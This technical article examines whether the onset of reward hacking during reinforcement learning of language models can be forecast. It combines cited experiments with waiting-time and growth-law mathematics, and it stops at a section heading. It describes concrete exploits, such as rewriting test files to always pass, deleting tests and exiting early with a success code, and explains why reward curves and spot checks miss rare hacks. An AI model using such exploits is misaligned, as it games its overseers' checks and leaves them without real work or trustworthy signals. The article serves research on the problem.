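# Exploit Discovery as a Rare Event and the Limits of Forecasting When Reward Hacking Begins

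## What the onset of reward hacking is and why its timing is disputed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use this method heavily for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reward hacking occurs when the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Its onset is the point in training when it becomes common, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast it.

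### A model that rewrites its tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a very simple case of reward hacking. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target, using each number exactly once. It works on two files: solution.py, which holds the problem and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the result. The model earns a reward of 1 if test.py returns True and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model does arithmetic for many training steps and slowly improves. Then, in one attempt, it replaces the check in test.py with a line that always returns True. It has not solved the problem, but it earns the same reward as for a correct solution, so the training algorithm makes the rewrite more likely next time.

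The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over possible attempts at a task. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes, here the result of test.py. The *true reward* measures what the designers wanted, here a correct expression with the right numbers in it. Khalifa and colleagues can compute the true reward because arithmetic is easy to check, but they don't use it in training. In most practical work, the true reward is unavailable. An *exploit* is a strategy that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and *reward hacking* is the use of exploits by a policy trained on the proxy.

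One environment can have several exploits. A model can also cheat here by changing the target in solution.py to a number it can reach. One model trained by Khalifa and colleagues cheated only in that way, while another, which had been given examples of cheating beforehand, almost exclusively targeted the test file. Larger coding environments have the same weakness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how their builders take a public code repository from before a bug fix, give the model the bug report, and reward the model if hidden tests pass on the resulting repository. Known exploits include deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a status code that signals success.

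Most recent experiments on the subject use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several rollouts of the same task and weights each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Training then makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. A success gets more weight when it is rare in its group. Under the formula for groups of eight in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a lone success gets a weight of about 2.5, while each of seven successes gets about 0.35. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

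A proxy reward and the true reward can almost always conflict. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies alike. But the definition requires only that such a change exist. It assumes nothing about how training moves through the possible policies, so it leaves open whether a given run will reach the exploit, and at which step.

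### Discovery, amplification and onset

People who speak of the moment when a model "starts" to hack may mean any of three things.

*Discovery* is the first time in a run that the policy samples an exploit and the exploit earns reward. Both conditions matter because an attempted exploit can fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, gave two small language models write access to the function that tested their code. A large share of rollouts rewrote that function from the first training step, but most of the rewrites failed because the models put in test cases that their own solutions could not pass. By about step 10 the models had returned to ordinary problem solving. From about step 25 they began rewriting the function again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this strategy came to dominate. Counting attempts would date the onset of hacking to the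 first step, before the dominant strategy appeared.

*Amplification* is the growth of an exploit's sampling probability as training reinforces it. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect added a hidden reward for the word "silver" to writing tasks unrelated to silver. The word appeared in almost no outputs for a while, then rose to about half of them in roughly 20 training steps.

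*Onset* is the training step at which the share of rollouts that hack first crosses a stated threshold. It can come long after the exploit is discovered. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against a language model judge that sometimes accepted a lone bracket or an empty phrase as a correct answer. Each trick that reached their onset threshold had already collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. These tricks earned about two or more rewards per step from the start, so discovery must have come almost immediately, and nearly all the time before onset was amplification. For an exploit that turns up once in a million rollouts, most of the time before onset is instead spent waiting for the first sample that finds it, and amplification may then take only a few dozen steps.

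Whether onset is predictable depends largely on whether it takes longer for the policy to discover an exploit or for training to amplify it, and published measurements do not always separate the two. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a flaw's *discoverability* (how soon the policy finds it) from its *exploitability* (how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards). This is nearly the same distinction, but they infer discoverability from the onset date, which already includes the early part of amplification.

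### How the definition moves the date

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first training step t at which H(t), the share of sampled rollouts that hack, is at least 0.5. If a run never reaches that threshold, its onset is recorded as the last step of training, which is only a lower bound.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use a lower threshold, requiring a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Their main experiment met this criterion near step 164. The hack rate was about 40% near step 180 and levelled off around 65%, so a 50% threshold would place the onset in the same training run after step 180.

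Wang and colleagues train against a judge that adds a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise or a fixed three-part layout, so they can track the score with and without the bonus. They define onset as the first step at which the average gap between the two scores passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring outputs that show the feature passes another. Since no single pair of thresholds is obviously right, they tried twelve. The twelve pairs placed onset between steps 91 and 95 in a run where the judge favoured certain words in health advice, and between steps 301 and 443 in a run where it favoured the three-part layout.

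Those two runs differ because hacking amplified at different speeds. When hacking goes from almost nothing to half of all outputs in 20 steps, every reasonable threshold gives nearly the same onset date. If hacking grows slowly, though, the date depends largely on the rule used to define onset, and a forecast that misses by 50 steps under one rule might be exact under another.

The definition of onset can also determine whether a model has one at all. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on data in which 5% of the examples were hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning. In two of the models, hacking levelled off at about 19% and about 40% of rollouts. Neither model has an onset under a 50% threshold, and only the second has one under a 25% threshold. Lyu and colleagues define onset as a rise of five percentage points over the starting level at two consecutive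 evaluations, which would presumably give both models an onset.

What counts as a hack also varies. Beigi and colleagues count a rollout only if it scores high on the proxy and close to zero on the true reward. In their experiments on overwritten tests, Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts to weaken the tests, and even correct solutions that come with a weakened test. These two conventions could give quite different onset dates for Wu and Tang's training runs, which had an early burst of failed rewrites.

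The choice of threshold affects what a successful forecast would prove. A low threshold places onset soon after the policy discovers the exploit. With a high threshold, an alarm raised when 10% of rollouts hack counts as advance warning, even though the policy found the exploit long before. Predicting the further rise in hacking is useful to anyone running the training, but it doesn't show that the discovery could have been predicted.

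### The argument that onset gives no warning

The case against forecasting can be set out in five steps.

1. At the start of training the policy almost never produces the exploit. Its *sampling probability* p, the chance that a single rollout contains it, is tiny.
2. Training can reinforce only what the policy samples and the proxy rewards. Before discovery, the exploit leaves no trace in the reward.
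3. During that wait the policy can raise its proxy reward only by getting better at the task, so proxy and true reward climb together.
4. Once a rollout does hit on the exploit, it earns full reward, often in a group where the honest attempts failed, and its probability grows quickly.
5. A run on the eve of discovery therefore looks just like a run that will never hack. The date of the jump hangs on a chance draw, and no earlier trend signals it.

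How small p must be for an exploit to count as rare depends on the size of the run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts. An exploit with a constant probability of one in 100,000 per rollout would appear about 0.77 times on average in a run of that size, and a little under half of such runs would never contain it. This is the *rare-event regime*, in which the expected number of appearances over the whole run is less than about one. EleutherAI, a research group, has pointed out that someone who could reliably estimate such small probabilities could declare some runs very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. These estimates are hard to make because many different texts can contain the same hack.

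The conclusion, however, goes further than the premises, which establish only that the *reward* contains no sign of the exploit before discovery. The probability of sampling the exploit might rise as the policy learns related skills, or the model's internal activity might change measurably. Either would be a *precursor*, a change that comes before onset and helps to predict it. The third step is also an idealization, since a policy may already be collecting reward from a milder exploit before it discovers the serious one.

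### Two views of the same jump

The view that such jumps come with little warning goes back at least to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan and colleagues saw true reward collapse suddenly in simulated tasks and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case. Skalse and colleagues also noted that reward hacking can occur suddenly. Both papers predate the current practice of training language models on coding tasks, and the transitions Pan and colleagues reported appeared mainly between separately trained policies as model size increased, not during a single training run. The two papers are therefore an early source of the argument above more than evidence for it.

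Prime Intellect takes the opposite view, calling reward hacking a "dynamics problem" in which the hidden reward competes with the legitimate one for influence over each update. It argues that a hack's frequency before training often predicts when it will emerge, and that rare hacks can still emerge, but slowly. Deng and colleagues agree that the dynamics are learnable, but not that the starting frequency is enough to predict onset. In their experiments, some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset, and the *recipe* (the starting model, task order and settings that define a run) made a large difference. They also found that repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different steps, so they try to predict a probability distribution over steps instead of a single step.

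The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. The rarest word in Prime Intellect's experiments appeared in 0.16% of outputs before training. At 128 outputs per step for 100 steps, that makes about 20 expected appearances without any reinforcement, so "slow but not impossible" is a finding about exploits that the policy was practically certain to discover. Lyu and colleagues had to make their tricks more frequent, by fine-tuning the model on examples of them, before any hacking set in. In the untouched model, 14 families of tricks together accounted for 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. A run without the added examples produced five such responses in 76,800 rollouts, and hacking never set in. Experiments that plant a findable exploit are therefore much more informative about amplification than about an exploit that nobody has seen and that the policy may or may not find.

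Several kinds of evidence bear on the remaining disputes. Mathematical models can show how the wait for discovery and the speed of reinforcement together determine when reward hacking begins. Experimenters can plant exploits to set p and observe what follows, and they can repeat the same training recipe to see how much the timing varies by chance. Measurements of a model's internals or early behaviour test whether there are precursors before hacking affects the reward. Statistical methods can bound the probability of exploits that have never appeared in a sample. Forecasts recorded before training are the most direct test of predictability, and reports from production training show whether the exploits companies encounter in practice resemble the planted ones.

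## Theory: a mathematical model of waiting for an exploit and then reinforcing it

The time to onset is the wait for discovery plus the time amplification then takes to reach the chosen threshold. This total is a *first-passage time*, the time until a random process first reaches a given state. Biologists model evolution in the same two stages, a population's wait for a useful mutation and then the mutation's spread, and some of their results apply here.

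### The wait for discovery

Suppose that every training step samples N rollouts, and that each rollout independently contains the exploit with the same probability p. All N rollouts miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of discovery in one step is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is very close to Np when Np is small. This h is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next step, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through t steps without discovery is (1 − h)^t. The wait therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/h, and for small h that is almost the same as an exponential distribution.

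With N = 256 and p = one in a million, the hazard is about 0.000256 per step and the mean wait is about 3,900 steps, but the mean is a poor predictor for any single run. One run in twenty finds the exploit within about 200 steps, half find it within about 2,700, and one in twenty still has not found it after about 11,700. The chance of discovery in a run of 1,000 steps is 23%.

The wait is also memoryless. A run that has gone 1,000 steps without the exploit has the same 23% chance of finding it in the next 1,000 as it had at the start. Watching the run therefore doesn't help someone who knows p exactly predict how much longer the wait will be. It helps a little if p is uncertain, because a long stretch without the exploit makes high values less plausible, but this only improves the estimate of the hazard. If the exploit is found in a run much shorter than the mean wait, it is almost equally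 likely to appear at any step.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which a model had to enter a three-colour passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model got it right in 60% of attempts before training, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the researchers changed the passcode to red-red-green, even groups of 256 contained no success. Every reward was zero, so the model had nothing to learn from and its success rate stayed at zero. GRPO doesn't rule out codes that have failed, as a person would, so even a thousand failures don't make the model more likely to try the right one.

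Since h is close to Np, doubling the number of rollouts roughly halves the mean wait. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking begins earlier with more rollouts per prompt. But larger groups also change how training reinforces an exploit after discovery, so the result doesn't show how much of the change comes from faster discovery.

### When the probability drifts during training

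Much of this analysis depends on the assumption that p is constant, which may well be false. Training on honest solutions changes the policy, which can change p as a side effect. Many exploits require several unlikely choices in a row. If an exploit takes four choices, each with a 3% chance, then p is about 0.8 in a million. If the model's growing skill with files and tests doubles each chance to 6%, p rises sixteenfold, even though training has never rewarded the exploit.

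Suppose p starts at one in a million, as before, but doubles every 100 steps. The expected number of samples of the exploit by step t is then

Λ(t) = N p₀ × (100 / ln 2) × (2^(t/100) − 1),

where p₀ is the starting value, and the chance of no discovery by step t is e^(−Λ(t)). The 5th percentile of the wait is now about 126 steps, the median about 430 and the 95th percentile about 636. The middle 90% of runs fall within a window of about 510 steps, compared with 11,500 when p is constant.

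The starting value also matters far less. With p₀ at one in a billion, the window runs from about step 1,040 to step 1,630. A thousandfold error in p₀ moves the date by roughly ten doublings, or 1,000 steps, whereas with a constant p it would multiply the mean wait by a thousand. However small p₀ is, the window never gets much wider than six doubling times. A forecaster needs the growth rate, because the predicted date changes almost in proportion to the doubling time. In the one-in-a-billion case, a doubling time of 200 steps instead of 100 moves the median from about step 1,420 to about step 2,640.

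The probability can also fall as the policy concentrates on methods that already work. If p starts at one in a million and halves every 100 steps, the expected number of samples containing the exploit over an endless run is 0.037. About 96% of such runs never discover the exploit, so in this case a clean early stretch is evidence that the run will stay clean.

Whether we can forecast the date of discovery therefore depends mainly on whether p is flat or rising. We can't tell which from the reward, because before discovery it is the same in all three cases. A forecaster would have to measure p, or something that moves with it, in another way, and then assume the trend continues through a range in which the exploit hardly ever appears in a sample.

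### Several exploits at once

If an environment has several exploits, each has its own hazard, and when all of them are rare the hazards add: h ≈ N(p₁ + p₂ + …). With a hundred different exploits at one in a million each, and 256 rollouts per step, the policy takes about 40 steps on average to find any one of them, but about 3,900 steps to find a particular one. The chance that a given exploit is found first is its probability divided by the sum of the probabilities of all the exploits.

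Forecasting that some exploit will appear soon is therefore much easier than forecasting which one. It also follows that a hazard estimated from a list of known exploits is too low, because it omits the hazard from exploits missing from the list, and nobody knows how large that is.

Once training starts to reinforce one exploit, the others no longer behave independently. Desai and Fisher's *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* analyses the same problem in asexual populations. When useful mutations are common, several spread at once in different lineages, but not all of them can take over. Something similar should happen in GRPO. If a mild exploit already earns full reward in every rollout of a group, a more serious exploit has no advantage over it, so training doesn't reinforce the serious one even when the policy samples it.

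### Three growth laws

How long the second stage takes depends on the training algorithm. The simplest case is a policy with two strategies, an exploit that always earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt that always fails and earns 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, called a *logit*, which a *softmax* function converts into the probability of choosing the exploit, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so when p is close to zero, even a sizeable change in θ hardly changes p.

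*Plain softmax policy gradient*, of which the classic version is an algorithm called REINFORCE, moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward here is just p, so the slope is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the effect of θ on p gives

dp/dt = a p²(1 − p)²,

where a is the learning rate. One factor of p is there because the policy has to sample the exploit in order to learn from it. The other comes from the flatness of the softmax function near zero. For small p the growth rate is close to ap², and the time to reach one half is about 1/(ap).

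In *GRPO*, the standard deviation that scales each reward is √(p(1 − p)) when the group is very large. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a success then gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when 1% of attempts succeed. As a result, p grows at a rate of a(p(1 − p))^(3/2) and takes a time of about 2/(a√p) to reach one half. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same difference by saying that REINFORCE maximizes p itself, while GRPO maximizes a function close to the arcsine of √p, which is much steeper near zero.

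Natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. With two strategies, this cancels one factor of p(1 − p) and leaves dp/dt = a p(1 − p), so the time to reach one half from a small starting p is about ln(1/p)/a. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to both its current share and how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the equivalence for softmax policies. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) obtains the same growth term for two actions, plus a noise term that corresponds to the random drift of gene frequencies in a population.

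Solving the three equations exactly gives the following times to reach p = 0.5, in units of 1/a.

| Starting p | Natural gradient | GRPO, very large groups | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 200 | 10,017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2,000 | 1,000,027 |

Learning rates aren't comparable between algorithms, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Making the exploit 10,000 times rarer triples the time under natural gradient, increases it about 100-fold under GRPO, and increases it more than 9,000-fold under plain softmax gradient. If honest attempts also earn reward, the exploit's lead over them shrinks, and under natural or plain gradient the time grows in inverse proportion to that lead. An exploit that earns 1.0 when honest attempts average 0.9 takes ten times as long as it would if they earned nothing.

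The GRPO column overstates how fast GRPO reinforces rare exploits, because real groups are small. When an exploit's probability p is one in a million, Mroueh's formula gives a success a weight of 1,000. But a lone success in a group of M rollouts can't get more than √(M − 1), which is about 16 even in a group of 256. Davis and Recht give the exact formula for finite groups, and it implies that GRPO follows the 1/p law again once p falls below about 1/M. It is then faster than plain softmax gradient only by a constant factor.

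Changing the weights doesn't get around this. In the family of methods that Davis and Recht analyse, the average weight for a finite group is a polynomial in p, so it stays bounded as p approaches zero. Another method they consider keeps drawing answers until it has enough correct ones and trains only on those. It performs gradient ascent on log p, so the number of updates it needs grows only as ln(1/p), but each update takes about 1/p rollouts per correct answer. The method therefore saves updates by drawing more samples for each one.

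Supervised fine-tuning avoids this delay. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) points out that its update isn't scaled by the policy's probability of sampling the right answer, because the training data supply that answer. In the two-strategy model, the time therefore grows only as ln(1/p). This is presumably why a few examples of cheating in the fine-tuning data had such a large effect in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

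Treating a language model as a switch with two positions is a simplification, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers some evidence that it can be useful. The researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate a mixture of 20 strategies, each of which answered questions for three of six labels and refused the rest. No strategy dominated at first. After reinforcement learning on questions with three of the labels, the one strategy that answered all three had a probability of nearly 1. However, the researchers had built these strategies into the model with explicit labels. A natural exploit is a loose family of texts, which may not all gain probability together.

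### Long plateaus without any chance

Under the 1/p law, a process with no randomness can look just like waiting for a lucky draw. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The actions can be read as an exploit, an honest method that usually works and a failed attempt, though the example has nothing to do with reward hacking. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training gets close to the best policy within 100 iterations. If the best action instead starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

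Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the bad starting point the average reward is 0.149, and the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's because the policy chooses it five times as often. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action's reward is only about 0.1 above the average and its probability is small, so its logit rises very slowly. The 7,000 iterations are therefore not a clean measurement of the 1/p law, because they also reflect the early setback and the small lead in reward.

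*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces the trap to the worst action, which keeps the average reward below what the dominant action earns, so training keeps reinforcing the dominant action. The paper's modified update removes the trap by suppressing the contributions of actions that do worse than average. Rarity still slows escape, because the bound on the escape time contains the reciprocal of the total probability of all actions except the dominant one. A policy that chooses the dominant action 99.9999% of the time would still be slow to change.

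Mei and colleagues used exact gradients, which involve no sampling, so every repetition of their example would jump at the same iteration. Anyone who knew the equation and the starting probabilities could compute that iteration. A long flat stretch followed by a jump is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a run was waiting for a rare discovery.

Competition between tasks can lengthen such plateaus. Schaul and colleagues analyse a policy that learns two tasks at once with a shared parameter. If J₁ and J₂ are its success rates, J₁ changes at the rate

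2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the 1/p law again, with a factor of 2 because two parameters feed the same logit. The second is interference from the other task, which is largest when that task is half learned. At J₂ = 0.5, any J₁ below about 15% falls. As J₂ approaches 1, the interference disappears and J₁ can start to recover, from a lower level than before. If an exploit works on one kind of task while the policy is learning another kind honestly, the exploit would therefore become less likely during the fastest honest progress and more likely only afterwards. This result depends on the two tasks pushing the shared parameter in opposite directions. If they pushed it in the same direction, honest progress would speed up the exploit's growth.

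Tasks with many steps can take much longer to learn. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the time to learn each one is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the decision two places earlier. If one decision takes 100 iterations, the decision two places later takes about 1,000, and the one two places after that takes over 30,000. This slowdown also occurs with exact gradients, but not with natural policy gradient. Li and colleagues designed the chain as a worst case, so it shows how slow plain softmax policy gradient can be but provides little evidence about typical exploits.

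### Why one lucky sample may not be enough

The growth laws describe average updates. When an exploit appears less than once per step, however, most updates don't contain it, and p moves in occasional jumps. Suppose that each rewarded sample multiplies p by a factor g, and that p stays the same in between. The first sample takes 1/(Np) steps on average, the second 1/(Npg), the third 1/(Npg²), and so on. Adding these up gives the mean time until the exploit appears in nearly every step:

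mean time = (1/(Np)) × g/(g − 1).

The individual waits are independent, so their variances also add, and the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((g − 1)/(g + 1)).

In the worked case, with 256 rollouts per step and a starting probability of one in a million, if p doubles with each sample (g = 2), the mean time to onset is about 7,800 steps and the standard deviation is 58% of the mean. With g = 1.2, the mean is about 23,400 steps and the standard deviation is 30%. With g = 1.01, the standard deviation is only 7%, but the mean is nearly 400,000 steps. Weak reinforcement would therefore make the onset of a rare exploit quite predictable, but would also delay it far beyond the end of any ordinary run. The rare exploits that take off within a run will mostly be those that need only one or a few samples, or those whose probability was rising anyway.

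Natural policy gradient is the extreme case, because in Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equations a single sample of an action with probability p shifts its logit by an amount proportional to 1/p. The ln(1/p) law is then an average over many runs with no change and a few in which one sample causes a large change. Practical algorithms often limit the size of updates by *clipping*, which Mroueh describes as keeping the ratio of new to old probability within a fixed range. A limit of 20% would correspond roughly to g = 1.2.

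The assumption that p stays the same between samples is also generous. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study what happens to a rare successful strategy when the group doesn't contain it. If the group contains both successes and failures, training reinforces the successes it has, and because probabilities must sum to one, a successful strategy that is missing from the group can lose out. For a strategy with probability τ, on a task where a fraction μ of all attempts succeed, the chance of such an update is

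(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

where N is now the size of the group. With half of all attempts succeeding and a strategy that occurs once in 1,000, this comes to 50% for groups of 2, 98% for groups of 8 and less than 2% for groups of 4,096. Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of the correct actions rose at every group size. In medium-sized groups, though, it became concentrated on a subset of them, and many of the others ended up less likely than they had been at the start.

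Their concern was that models forget rare correct solutions, but the mathematics is the same for an exploit that earns the same reward as a correct solution. Suppose a lucky sample raises p from one in a million to two in a million. The next sample of the exploit is still nearly 2,000 steps away on average, and in the meantime thousands of groups reinforce honest solutions to the same kinds of task. p may well fall back to its starting value before the exploit appears again. On tasks where honest attempts always fail, by contrast, groups without the exploit produce no update, and its probability there changes only through what the policy learns on other tasks.

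Evolutionary biology has a standard treatment of such losses. Desai and Fisher consider a population of N individuals in which useful mutations arise at a rate U per individual and raise the growth rate by s. Most of these mutations die out by chance while only a few individuals carry them, and a fraction of about s survives. The mean wait for a mutation that lasts is therefore 1/(NUs) generations, compared with 1/(NU) for any useful mutation to arise. *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024) gives the surviving fraction as s/(1 + s), so about 19 out of 20 useful mutations with a 5% advantage disappear. Simulations in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* apply this method directly by drawing an exponential waiting time and then drawing at random whether the mutation spreads or vanishes.

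For exploits, the corresponding hazard is Npq, where q is the chance that a newly discovered exploit takes hold. If q is one in ten, the mean wait in the worked case rises from 3,900 steps to 39,000. The analogy is imperfect because a mutation can disappear entirely. An exploit that fades only becomes rare again, since a softmax policy never gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

Luck in early sampling can affect whether a policy learns to hack, even when the exploit isn't rare. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy that chooses among a faithful strategy with an average reward of 0.8, a hacking strategy with a reward of 1 and a third option with a lower reward. With exact gradients, a policy that was initially unlikely to hack learned the faithful strategy first and moved to hacking only with further training. With small groups of samples and large updates, identical starting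 points led to widely different policies after the same number of steps. Some runs learned to hack even from starting points that looked safe with exact gradients, because they happened to sample the hack early. A simulation with three actions can't show how large this effect is in a language model, and Geodesic doesn't claim that it does.

### Which stage decides the date

The balance between the two stages depends on how often the policy is expected to sample the exploit. The table assumes 256 rollouts per step, 1,000 steps and a constant p until discovery.

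| p | Expected samples per step | Expected samples per run | Chance of discovery in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.56 | 2,560 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.026 | 25.6 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00026 | 0.256 | 23% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0000026 | 0.0026 | 0.26% |

When the policy samples the exploit about once per step or more, it discovers the exploit almost immediately, and amplification takes up nearly all of the time before onset. Chance still affects the onset date, as Geodesic's simulations show, but the date depends mostly on the starting probability, the exploit's reward advantage and the algorithm. Researchers could measure or vary all three before training.

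At a rate of one in 10,000, the first exploit sample takes about 39 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. This wait can be longer than the amplification that follows if hacking spreads as fast as it did in Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver". Desai and Fisher make the corresponding comparison for evolution, between the wait for a lasting mutation, 1/(NUs), and the time it needs to spread, about ln(Ns)/s. Even when the wait is longer, chance shifts discovery by only a small part of the run. As a share of the run's length, the standard deviation is about one divided by the expected number of exploit samples per run, here about 4%. Weak reinforcement can still delay onset beyond the end of the run, but that delay depends mostly on the growth law rather than on chance.

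Chance discovery dominates the timing only when the expected number of discoveries falls below about one per run. Whether the exploit appears at all is then a matter of luck, and with a constant p no step is a better guess than any other. A forecaster who knew p could still calculate the 23% chance in the table, and a chance of about 40% for a run with twice as many rollouts.

If p changes during training, the expected number of times the policy samples the exploit is the sum of Np over all steps. An exploit can therefore start in the rare-event regime and leave it before anyone has seen a sample. If p stays at one in a million, the expected number over 1,000 steps is 0.256. If p starts at that value and doubles every 100 steps, the expected number is about 38, even without reinforcement, and discovery is practically certain.

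## Why reward curves can look healthy until the exploit appears

While an exploit is rare, the proxy reward measures the true reward almost perfectly. A rising reward curve is therefore good evidence that the model is getting better at the task, but it gives very little information about how close the run is to an exploit.

### A worked example

Suppose that honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and that a success scores 1 on both measures and a failure 0 on both. A hack scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. If a share ε of rollouts are hacks, the average true reward is 0.4(1 − ε) and the average proxy reward is higher by exactly ε. The correlation between the two scores across rollouts is

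r = (1 − ε) × √(0.24 / ((0.4 + 0.6ε)(0.6 + 0.4ε))).

| Hack share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.400006 | 0.399996 | 0.99998 |
| 0.1% | 0.4006 | 0.3996 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Between the first row and the third, the exploit becomes a thousand times more common, yet the correlation drops by only 0.02.

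Developers can't compute this correlation in ordinary training because they don't have the true reward. They could check a sample of rollouts by hand, but if one rollout in 100,000 is a hack, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1. Even if 0.1% of rollouts were hacks, a sample of that size would miss them all 37% of the time.

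The proxy curve alone is even less informative. With 256 rollouts per step, chance moves the average by about 0.03 from one step to the next. Hacks raise the average by 0.6ε, so they must reach about 5% of rollouts before their effect is as large as this noise. Even then, the increase looks like progress. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy, which is not available to the training process, stagnated or fluctuated.

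Hacks become visible sooner on hard tasks. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time and 0.1% of attempts are hacks, the correlation falls to about 0.95. About one in eleven rewarded rollouts is then a hack, compared with one in 400 in the original example. Developers who check by hand are therefore most likely to find a hack among successes on tasks the model almost never solves, but only once the policy has sampled the exploit.

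### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of correlation. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

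Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also less strict than a count of hacks. Suppose training doubled the success rate of honest rollouts from 40% to 80%, but 40% of all rollouts became hacks that earned no true reward. The average true reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.48, so this would not count as reward hacking under their definition.

Their main theorem bounds how far the true reward can fall. Write ΔT and ΔP for the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, and σ_T and σ_P for the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Then

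ΔT ≥ (σ_T / (r σ_P)) × (ΔP − σ_P √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It equals the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over samples from the new policy, minus 1.

If the base policy in the worked example hacks once in 100,000 rollouts and the new policy hacks every time, χ² is 99,999. The proxy gains 0.6 and the term subtracted from that gain is almost exactly 1, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4, which is also the actual loss. A correlation of 0.99998 is therefore compatible with losing all of the true reward.

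Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing √χ² during training, with a coefficient of σ_P√(1 − r²). They tested such penalties in four realistic environments and a small gridworld, in all of which the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimizing without a penalty pushed the true reward well below the base policy's level in all five environments. In a traffic simulator, for example, the true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380 without a penalty, but rose to about −1,150 with the best χ² penalty.

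The penalty is hard to set for a rare exploit, though. The right coefficient in the worked example is about 0.003, but someone who estimated the correlation r from 1,000 rollouts would usually get exactly 1, and the formula would then give a penalty of zero.

### Sudden drops between models of different sizes

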